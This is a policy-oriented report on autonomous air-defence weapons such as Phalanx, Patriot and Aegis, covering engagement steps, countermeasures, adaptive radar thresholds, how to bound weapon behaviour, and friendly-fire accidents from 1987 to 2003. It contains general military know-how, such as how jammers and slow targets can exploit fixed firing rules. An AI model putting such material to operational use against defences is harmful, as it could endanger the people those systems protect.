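# Setting limits on autonomous defensive weapons that adapt to countermeasures

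## How automatic defences work, and what it means to bound them

An automatic air defence is a weapon system that detects incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft with its own sensors, usually a radar, and can aim and fire at them under computer control. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory built the first one, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that at least 89 countries had such systems and that 63 of them had deployed more than one type. Some are close-in guns that protect a single ship or base, such as the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper. Others, such as the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, fire missiles and cover a much larger area.

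Attackers try to deceive, jam or overwhelm these defences, and they change their methods when the old ones stop working. Designers have therefore built defences that can adapt too. The more a weapon can change, the harder it is for its owner to predict what it will do, so the owner needs to know which limits on its behaviour will hold even as it adapts.

These defences are automated because time is short. Goalkeeper's shells reach about 2 km, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in under seven seconds. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists Goalkeeper's response time as five to six seconds, which leaves a person very little time to check the computer's work.

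### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a missile comes over the horizon towards a warship. The ship's radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes, and the computer registers a detection when an echo rises far enough above the background noise.

The computer then joins successive detections into a track, its running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. It does this with a filter, a calculation that predicts and then corrects. Before each new echo the filter works out where the object ought to be. Afterwards it moves the estimate part of the way towards what the radar measured:

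new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1. If the filter predicts a range of 5,000 metres, the radar measures 5,040 and the gain is 0.25, the new estimate is 5,010 metres. With a higher gain, the estimate lags less when the target turns but includes more of the radar's measurement error.

The next step, classification, is relatively crude. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, air defences generally identify threats by checking whether an object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies within preset limits. Missile systems often add identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, since an aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken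 transponder. Close-in guns mostly lack IFF. Operators can also load the flight paths of civil and friendly aircraft, which the system uses to work out where it is safe to fire.

If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. A close-in gun usually takes the most imminent one first. Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and whether that place is worth defending with an interceptor. A defensive system then assigns a weapon to the target, and it may have to ration weapons if it is tracking more targets than it can engage. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at the same time.

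The computer aims the gun ahead of the missile, at the point where the shell should meet it. Goalkeeper fires 4,200 rounds a minute, or 70 a second. Finally, the radar shows whether the missile has broken up or is still coming. If it is still coming and there is time, the system fires again.

American military planners call much the same sequence "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses it to argue that people should ask which steps a machine performs alone, as well as how autonomous it is overall. A machine that follows a target a person has already identified raises far fewer worries than one that finds the target itself.

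### Who decides to fire

Writers on these weapons describe a person's role by where it sits in relation to this loop. With a human in the loop, the system prepares the shot and an operator must approve it. With a human on the loop, the system selects targets and fires by itself, within set limits, while an operator watches and can stop it. This is called supervised autonomy. With a human out of the loop, nobody is watching who could stop the system.

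Air defences use the first two arrangements, and many can switch between them. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that all are meant to operate under supervision. They assume that close-in guns normally run with a human on the loop because these guns are the last line of defence. Patriot and Iron Dome crews choose the mode to suit the threat. On US Navy warships, the Aegis combat system's fully automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The landmine is the plainest example of a weapon with nobody in the loop at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

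A weapon can be autonomous even if a person supervises it. The ICRC classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention once a person has activated it, and the definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in the UN talks is similar.

Public descriptions of human control deserve some suspicion. Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue of 28 air defence systems from open sources, many of them manufacturers' publicity, and they warn that these sources are often vague and sometimes contradictory about autonomy. Their entry on the Russian AK-630M naval gun, for example, cites one report that the gun needs no human supervision and another that an operator supervises it from a command centre. Both reports may be true if they describe different modes.

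Watts and Bode call the operator's veto over the French Crotale Next Generation missile system time-restricted, which seems fair given the system's response time of six seconds. An operator who must understand what the system shows, doubt it and press a button in that time will mostly let the system fire. Requiring a person to approve each shot does not guarantee a good decision either. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* chose to shoot down an Iranian airliner that their Aegis system had correctly shown to be climbing.

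### Countermeasures and the usual replies

A countermeasure is anything an attacker does to defeat a defence. Each common countermeasure disrupts a particular step of the engagement, and a counter-countermeasure is a feature of the defence that keeps that step working.

Chaff and jamming disrupt detection and tracking. Chaff is a cloud of metal-coated fibres that returns a large false echo. It slows to the speed of the wind within seconds, so a radar that measures speed can discard the echo. A noise jammer transmits radio energy that hides the target's echo. In response, the radar can switch to another frequency or narrow its beam, or an infrared camera can take over the tracking. A deceptive jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back a delayed copy, which creates a false target at the wrong range. Designers counter this by varying the pulses so that an old copy no longer matches.

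Manoeuvring makes a missile harder to hit, because a shell takes a second or two to arrive and the missile may have turned by then. Raising the filter's gain helps, and so does using an interceptor that can steer. A simpler tactic is saturation, in which the attacker sends more objects than the defence can engage. The defender then needs to rank targets well, carry plenty of ammunition and share the load with other units. Decoys imitate the real target to cause classification errors, so the defence must tell warheads from decoys and debris. This task, called discrimination, is especially hard in space.

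These responses have gaps of their own. A speed filter that rejects chaff and birds may also reject a slow drone. Attackers also keep developing new countermeasures. Rahman (2025), in *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence*, argues for AI in missile defence but expects decoys and jamming to develop alongside it. The ICRC lists enemy countermeasures, hacking and unforeseen interactions between weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

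### Four ways for a defence to adapt

The mildest kind of adaptation is a filter that adjusts its own parameters. A tracking filter can raise its gain when its predictions start to miss, which suggests that the target is turning. Detection offers an even clearer case, because background noise changes with weather, terrain and jamming. With a fixed threshold, a noisy day would flood the computer with false alarms. Many radars therefore average the noise power in N small cells of range around the one under test, and set the threshold at *a* times that average. If the noise is ordinary receiver noise, equally strong in every cell, the probability of a false alarm in one test is

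P = (1 + a/N)^(−N)

The formula does not include the noise level, so with 16 cells and a tolerated false-alarm rate of one in a million, *a* is about 22 however noisy the day is. The threshold changes with the noise, while the false-alarm rate stays constant. This guarantee holds only if the noise level is the same across the cells. At the edge of a chaff cloud, some cells are much noisier than others, and false alarms multiply. A jammer that raises the noise only in the neighbouring cells can push the threshold up and hide a real target. Adjustable thresholds and filters of this sort are standard radar engineering, although the settings of a particular weapon are rarely public.

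A defence can also select among stored modes. Crotale's software chooses between radar and infrared sensors, and the operator can override the choice. Watts and Bode take this from a trade publication, but the claim is unsurprising and counts as documented in a fielded system. The modes form a finite list, which helps the owner because testers can try every switch from one mode to another, though not in every situation that might trigger it. A system with five modes has twenty possible switches.

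Offline updates are changes people make between missions through new software, new data or retraining. From 2012 the Dutch defence ministry had Thales, Goalkeeper's manufacturer, modernise sixteen of the guns, and sea trials ended in 2018. The work included new algorithms, which detect targets and switch between them faster, according to Dutch press reports cited by Watts and Bode. Offline updating is also well documented in outline, though the technical details are not public. The owner can test an update before anyone relies on it, but each update weakens the existing evidence because trials of the old software only partly apply to the new version.

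Online learning is the most far-reaching form of adaptation, because the system changes its own decision rules from experience while it operates. The public evidence for it consists of research and claims. Boulanin and Verbruggen called machine learning in weapons still experimental in 2017, but that judgement is now old. Rahman, writing in 2025, describes AI missile defences as learning from new threats in real time, but supports this with a simulation that uses assumed error rates, not with the record of a system in service. The article concludes that AI does better on false positives, even though the AI system starts with a false-positive rate of 0.5, against 0.15 for the conventional one. Its assumed false-negative rate is also worse, at 0.2 against 0.10.

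There are strong reasons to be cautious about fielding such a system. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, a short paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, Tate (2019) argues that the normal sequence of tests is inadequate for a system that may modify its own logic after it enters service. Lundgren and Wood go further and think such a weapon would probably be unlawful, because states must review new weapons before using them and must be able to limit their effects. That conclusion looks right for a weapon whose learned part makes the final decision to fire, but it is less obviously right where something outside the learned part enforces a limit.

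*Target profiles* (2020), by the British advocacy group Article 36, proposes a ban on systems that could change the conditions under which they will apply force. This limit is attractive but somewhat unclear. An adaptive filter leaves the rule "fire at objects closing faster than a set speed" unchanged, but it changes the estimated speed, and therefore which objects meet the rule.

### Bounds and predictions

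A bound is a limit that the system's behaviour is guaranteed, or shown with stated confidence, not to cross. It differs from a prediction, which is a claim about what the system will do on a given occasion. Warships, for example, have long carried a cut-out that breaks the firing circuit whenever the gun points at the ship's own mast or bridge. The captain can be sure that the gun will never fire into that sector, even without knowing when it will fire or at what.

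Let *b(x)* be what the system does in circumstances *x*. To predict its behaviour, one must know which *x* will occur and work out *b(x)*. To bound its behaviour, one must show that *b(x)* stays inside a permitted set for every *x* in a stated range. A bound does not specify exactly what the system will do, but unlike a prediction, it covers cases that nobody foresaw, provided they fall in the range.

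Limits matter for autonomous weapons because their users cannot make predictions in the ordinary sense. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain the core problem: the environment triggers the weapon, so the user does not know the specific target, time or place. They propose restricting the weapon's settings and surroundings, and letting a person supervise and intervene. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty with limits of this kind on the type of target and on the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation.

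An owner can bound at least five things. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| What the owner limits | Example | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only objects closing at 200 to 1,000 metres a second | Sensor readings of the target |
| Area | No fire into a sector that holds a friendly ship | Readings of the weapon's own position and aim |
| Time | Automatic mode ends after ten minutes | A clock |
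| Number of engagements | Four launches, then a person must authorise more | A counter, or the size of the magazine |
| Rate of fire | At most one launch every five seconds | A timer in the firing circuit |

The right-hand column matters most when an enemy is trying to interfere with the weapon. Jamming cannot change a counter inside the launcher, so a limit of four launches holds however badly the enemy confuses the radar. Limits set by the clock and the timer hold for the same reason, and the timer also gives a supervisor a moment to step in. Limits on area are nearly as reliable for a gun bolted to a deck, but less reliable for a vehicle that finds its position by satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam.

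Target type is the weakest bound, because the system can guarantee only that it fires at objects whose *measured* speed and course fit the profile. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, notes that Phalanx and Goalkeeper search for anything within speed and angle limits that operators set, and will destroy a friendly object that matches. That would be a disaster even though the system stayed within its bound.

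Some limits rest on statistics. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that it violates the limit in fewer than about 1 per cent of cases. This reasoning requires the trials to be a fair sample of later use, and an opponent has a strong reason to create conditions that the trials did not cover. *AI and International Security* (2023), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes algorithms as brittle because they can work very well within certain conditions but break outside them. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), its guide to testing during development, likewise warns that opaque software or AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

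### Predictable to the owner, unpredictable to the attacker

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2020), distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs its task as well as it did in tests or earlier use. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate its individual actions in the field. A close-in gun with fixed rules can have high technical predictability but low operational predictability, because it works as designed but its next action depends on what flies towards it.

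A working paper for the expert group in the UN talks, CCW GGE (2019), also argues that every autonomous system is somewhat unpredictable because its surroundings trigger it, and that machine learning adds uncertainty about the process inside. It proposes constraining the task, the environment, the time and the area, which makes the consequences easier to foresee even when individual actions remain uncertain. Older defensive weapons already operate under many of these constraints. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that their users know roughly where force will fall, are present to notice changes, and deal with simple targets such as shells and missiles in the air.

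An enemy who knows a defensive system's rules can exploit them. If a gun always fires at the nearest threat first, the enemy can send a cheap drone ahead to draw fire away from the missile behind it. If the enemy knows the minimum speed at which the gun will fire, it can send something slower. A good defence is therefore hard for an opponent to predict. It might change frequencies at random, for instance, and its designers can use game theory, the mathematics of such contests, to work out how best to randomise. But the owner also wants the weapon to be predictable to the people who must stand near it or fly past it.

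Bounds are a partial solution, because a system can vary its behaviour freely inside limits that its owner knows. A radar can pick its next frequency at random from an approved list without adding any risk to friendly aircraft. Limits on firing are harder to set, because an enemy who discovers them can exploit them. The enemy can approach safely through a sector where the gun will never fire, and may be able to do the same through a corridor reserved for airliners. Owners therefore keep these limits secret, so outsiders have to take much of the assurance about them on trust.

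## Phalanx: a ship's gun with fixed rules

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that warships carry as their last defence against missiles. Its origins go back to October 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made Styx missiles. Navies had prepared for attacks by piloted aircraft and had little that could stop a small missile flying low. General Dynamics adapted an army anti-aircraft gun for the job, and the first production guns went aboard the US carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980. According to *MK 15*, a public US Navy fact sheet, the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a missile, and then automatically assesses whether it has destroyed it.

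The gun's rules for choosing targets are short, and their outline is public. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from an article by a former US sailor on NavWeaps, a reference site for naval weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite the same article when they describe Phalanx, so their description does not independently confirm it.

### Why the gun fires without waiting

Radar waves travel almost in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is fairly close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first detect it is roughly

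d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where *d* is in kilometres, *h₁* is the height of the antenna in metres and *h₂* is the height of the missile. (Plain geometry would give a factor of 3.57, but the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards and extends the view.) For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the square roots are 4.47 and 2.24, and the distance is about 28 km.

A missile at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes 32 seconds. The table combines these figures with the distances NavWeaps gives for each stage of an engagement, with miles taken as nautical miles.

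| Stage | Distance from ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile clears the horizon | 28 km | 92 s | 32 s |
| Search radar picks it up and the software starts a track | 18.5 km | 62 s | 22 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 11 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 4 s |
| Missile enters the gun's effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s | 2 s |

About 95 per cent of the time has gone before the gun can count on hitting anything.

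On these figures, though, an operator facing one subsonic missile has nearly fifty seconds between the start of the track and the first shot. That is long enough to look at a screen and press a button, so the time available doesn't by itself justify automatic fire against a single slow missile that the radar picks up promptly. The argument for automation rests on worse cases. A fast missile leaves only 17 seconds. Echoes from the waves can delay the detection of anything flying at 5 metres. Several missiles may also arrive together, and Phalanx can process up to six threats at a time. The crew can't know in advance which case they will face, so they have to choose the mode before the attack. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) gives a similar reason from the US Navy, that the gun exists to respond faster than people can.

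The attacker's choice of height also makes a large difference to the warning time. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* gives the speed and height of the Iraqi Silkworm missile fired at the battleship *Missouri* in 1991 as 605 knots (311 metres a second) and 375 feet (114 metres). An antenna 20 metres above the sea would have a missile at that height in its line of sight from about 62 km away, 200 seconds before impact. At 5 metres, the same missile would have given the defenders less than 90 seconds.

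### Correcting the aim

Once the tracking radar has locked on to a target, the computer points the gun ahead of it and opens fire. The same radar then tracks the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between the rounds and the target, and moves the gun to close it. Engineers call this closed-loop fire control, because the result of the shooting feeds back into the aim. An open-loop gun relies on its first calculation, so if the wind is stronger than expected or the mounting is slightly out of line, it keeps missing by the same amount.

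A simplified version of the correction has the same form as the tracking filter described earlier:

new aim = old aim + gain × (target position − position of the rounds)

Suppose a misaligned mounting sends the rounds 4 metres wide and the gain is 0.5. The first correction reduces the miss to 2 metres, the second to 1 metre and the third to half a metre. These corrections don't require the computer to identify the cause of the error.

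The feedback is delayed because rounds leave the barrel at 1,113 metres a second and need at least 1.3 seconds to cover the gun's effective range. By then the gun, firing 75 rounds a second, has about a hundred in the air. NavWeaps says that the third round is usually on target. If so, that accuracy comes from the initial aim, because the first round has travelled only 30 metres when the third leaves the barrel. The feedback helps to aim the rest of the burst, which can't be very long because a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds.

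This is the mildest kind of adaptation, because the loop changes only the direction of the barrel. A badly tuned loop could scatter rounds, but it could not add a new kind of object to the list of things the gun may fire at. The loop also doesn't protect against a wrong choice of target. If the radar has locked on to a friendly aircraft, the loop steers the rounds onto that aircraft.

The rules change between missions, when the navy installs a new version. After Argentine Exocet missiles hit several British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, the US Navy mounted a Phalanx on the *Stoddard*, a retired destroyer, and spent a year testing it against many kinds of targets, including missiles with live warheads. The lessons went into a version called Block 1, and further trials led to Block 1A, which had a new computer and software for missiles that dive or turn hard. Each change followed live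 firing, so the navy had some evidence about the new rules before crews depended on them.

### The limits on the gun

NavWeaps describes five limits on when and where Phalanx will fire:

- Mechanical stops and software prevent it from firing into the ship's own structure.
- It opens fire only when a target is within about two miles, or at another range that the software judges best.
- It discards anything moving away, and considers only objects whose heading and speed would let them hit the ship.
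- It ignores objects slower than a minimum speed or faster than a maximum. The operator can adjust both by hand.
- It engages by itself only if the crew has switched it to automatic. In standby it does not fire.

These limits apply equally to friendly and hostile missiles and aircraft, and Phalanx, like most close-in guns, has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The crew must therefore keep friendly pilots away or keep the gun switched off.

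The range limit also applies only to the target, not to the rounds. A round that misses can travel about 5.5 km at the best angle, nearly four times the gun's effective range. The stops protect only the ship that carries the gun. The US Army's land version, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, partly solves this problem by firing explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out, so that live ammunition doesn't fall on friendly troops. The naval rounds can't destroy themselves because they are solid metal with no explosive filling.

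The switch is the most dependable of the five because it doesn't rely on the radar measuring anything correctly. But it works just as reliably when the crew have chosen the wrong setting. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby and did not fire.

### Three accidents

In October 1989 the American amphibious ship *El Paso* was firing its Phalanx in a routine exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia, when projectiles or fragments from the gun struck another ship in the exercise, the *Iwo Jima*, killing one officer and injuring a sailor. The usual account is that the gun had already hit its target drone and fired again as the drone fell towards the sea, with the *Iwo Jima* in the line of fire. That would fit the gun's rule for ceasing fire, which is to keep shooting until the target disappears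 from the radar or changes speed and course abruptly, a sign that it is breaking up. A damaged drone that is still in one piece and falling towards the ship may do neither. In that case the gun would have followed its rule by continuing to fire, and it had no rule for checking what lay beyond the drone.

The second accident happened on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The frigate *Jarrett* was two or three miles from *Missouri*, with its Phalanx in automatic mode, when the battleship launched chaff to confuse an incoming missile. *Jarrett*'s gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit *Missouri*. Most had lost so much energy that they bounced off, but one went through a thin bulkhead and an empty guest cabin. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* reports no casualties.

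Accounts differ on when the burst occurred. The Department of Defense describes it as part of the engagement in which the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down the Silkworm. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later, after *Gloucester* had left, when another British ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a second missile. If that is right, *Jarrett*'s gun responded to a countermeasure against a missile that did not exist. The War Zone also reports that during the real attack, *Missouri*'s four guns were also on automatic but did not fire, and the missile was out of range of *Jarrett*'s gun.

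It is less clear which rules *Jarrett*'s gun followed. It was set to automatic and fired without human approval, as it should in that mode. But the minimum speed should have ruled out drifting chaff. The US Department of Defense calls the burst a malfunction but doesn't name the part that failed. Something may have broken, or the radar may have briefly measured a speed inside the limits, in which case the software applied its rules correctly to bad data. Either way, the rounds reached a ship at more than twice the gun's effective range, a risk that none of the five limits covered.

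The third accident involved a person's decision to fire. On 4 June 1996, during a multinational exercise west of Hawaii, a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* to shoot at. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial record, the aircraft approached at 340 knots and 700 feet, with the target 5.5 to 6 km behind it. The aircraft would therefore pass the ship about half a minute before the target did. The crew needed to wait for the aircraft to pass, but they fired early and shot it down. Both aviators ejected, and *Yūgiri* picked them up.

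The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault and said the gun's programming should have prevented it from hitting the aircraft. That October, the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that Japanese investigators blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the crew to fire before anyone had confirmed where the aircraft was, and the captain for failing to notice the mistake. According to NavWeaps, the gun was under manual control and its radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. Many people want a human to approve each use of force by an autonomous weapon, but here an officer gave that approval without knowing what he was approving.

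Taiwan's navy had made a similar mistake two years earlier, with the gun in automatic mode. In September 1994 the frigate *Cheng Kung* shot down a civilian jet that was towing a target, killing all four people on board. The captain had ordered automatic engagement because he worried about firing too late. A weapons officer misread an ambiguous radio reply as clearance and activated the gun, which opened fire 3.9 seconds before the jet would have flown past. A button in the ship's operations room could have stopped the gun, but the crew was short-handed and nobody was using that panel.

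Accidents like this are a reason to doubt that a supervisor limits the weapon much in practice. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, argues that operators of air defences have gone from controlling the weapon to passively watching it, and have at times lost track of how it was choosing targets. His argument also covers larger systems, including the kind that have shot down friendly aircraft in war. Phalanx's rules are simple enough for a crew to learn by heart, so ignorance of the software is a less likely explanation for the accidents involving *Yūgiri* and *Cheng Kung*. Their crews did not know the aircraft's position.

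### A success in the Red Sea

On 30 January 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen launched a cruise missile that got within two kilometres of the US destroyer *Gravely*. The ship's Phalanx shot it down, according to European Security & Defence. At 300 metres a second, the missile was less than seven seconds from impact. If the crew had begun to discuss the target at that distance, they would probably have lost the ship's last chance to hit it. The interception is combat evidence in favour of making the gun automatic, though a single case is little evidence of how often the gun would succeed.

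Phalanx followed the same short list of rules in the Red Sea and in the accidents, but the surroundings differed. The rules are based on two assumptions, that anything flying at the ship at the right speed is hostile and that nothing friendly is within reach of the rounds. A captain can often make both true by keeping friendly aircraft from flying directly at the ship and friendly ships more than 5.5 km away before switching the gun to automatic. *Jarrett* could not easily keep its distance from *Missouri*, which it was there to support.

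## Patriot and Aegis: friendly aircraft shot down

A captain has to keep friendly forces more than five kilometres away to use Phalanx safely. Commanders cannot keep them out of range of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence, or Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. These systems' missiles can reach aircraft many tens of kilometres away, and most aircraft within that distance may be friendly. Both systems therefore need a way to tell friends from enemies, and both rely on people who can hold back a launch. Between 1988 and 2024 these safeguards failed at least four times, and American crews shot down an airliner and three friendly military jets.

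A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station for the crew. It has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

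Safeguard's designers could leave most of the battle to a computer because little else flies at the edge of space and a nuclear war would justify large risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Early studies suggested that its rules were too brittle for such an ambiguous setting, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to direct each step. The Army was very pleased with the results. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of automation in air defence, but says it had no effect.

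### A rule that protected the radar

A radar gives away its position whenever it transmits. An anti-radiation missile homes on that signal, so an attacker can use one to destroy the radar or frighten the crew into switching it off. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no general task of shooting at aircraft. But a battery can't stop anything without its radar, so the rules of engagement also let crews fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. This permission, a counter-countermeasure, led to the first loss.

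The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the second jet's pilot and navigator.

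The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and because it sent no reply identifying it as friendly. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. If the missiles on a list dive at anywhere from 250 to 1,000 metres a second, for example, a rule wide enough to cover them all will also cover a jet coming in to land.

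A correct IFF reply would still have saved the aircraft, because it would have ruled out the missile classification. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of code, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure of a type that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The board judged that the battery's missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure affecting the Tornado's whole IFF set would also have stopped its Mode 1 replies.

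When a friendly aircraft's IFF transponder breaks, the aircraft loses its protection, and its failure to reply counts as evidence that it is hostile. The RAF had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but crews could follow it only if they knew their IFF had failed. The commander who reviewed the inquiry therefore recommended that every aircraft exchange a test query with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off the cockpit warning.

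The battery had little contact with others who might have recognised the Tornado. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had trained little on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but if the target had been a real missile, the same delay could have let it destroy the radar and kill them.

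American investigators stressed the Tornado's failed transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, a US Defense Department news story, reports their conclusion that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but listed those rules among the causes. Its view is more useful for designing limits. The aircraft matched Patriot's target profile and the crew made the required checks before firing, so the battery destroyed a friendly aircraft without breaking any limit on target type.

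### A false track and an ambiguous order

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired again. They left batteries in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could still classify tracks, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Hawley describes how this arrangement failed in April 2003. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director, who coordinated the batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Either the director did not know which mode they were in or he forgot under pressure.

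The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

A launcher in standby could not fire at a false track, however convincing the track was. The weakness in this limit was that a single command both prepared a launcher and, in automatic mode, released the missile. A separate firing order would have let the director prepare launchers without attacking, but it would not have stopped the missile's seeker from picking up an object other than the one the crew thought they were shooting at.

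The false track also shows that a defence can face something like a countermeasure without an enemy, since accidental interference had the same effect as a deceptive jammer. *The Register's Patriot missile (2004)* quotes a journalist embedded with US forces who also described spurious missile tracks on Patriot.

Ricks (2004) writes in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the official report on White's death took more than 20 months to appear, partly because the head of US Central Command asked for a review of its findings. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley argues that this was unfair because the board knew the outcome, whereas the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

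The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements in a war, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. But the restriction more or less removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### Many friends and few enemies

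The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and certainly or probably stopped each one. The panel thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

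That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose that a computer recognises every missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile. About half of the alarms its crew see will be false, even though it misidentifies only 0.02 per cent of friendly flights.

The number of chances to make a mistake was larger still, because several batteries could see the same aircraft. With about 60 batteries, the upper limit is

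41,000 flights × 60 batteries ≈ 2.5 million observations

At one error per million, two to three million observations would produce two or three mistakes. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, so by this measure it was extremely accurate. Its record looks much worse when measured per engagement, because two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A commander deciding whether to trust an alarm needs the error rate per engagement, which changes with the number of friendly aircraft in the sky even if the software stays the same.

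The panel found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Links between Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft were also much weaker than planners tended to assume. The panel wanted better identification, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software and displays that gave operators more control. A corridor still protects an aircraft whose transponder has failed, as long as the pilot can stay inside it.

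Giving operators more control helps only if they know how to use it. After 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. By Hawley's account, it then taught them drills by rote and encouraged them to trust the system without question. Psychologists call the resulting error automation bias, in which a person accepts a computer's answer and either doesn't look for evidence against it or discounts that evidence. Boredom makes this bias worse. An Army general who wrote to Hawley's laboratory after the losses described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

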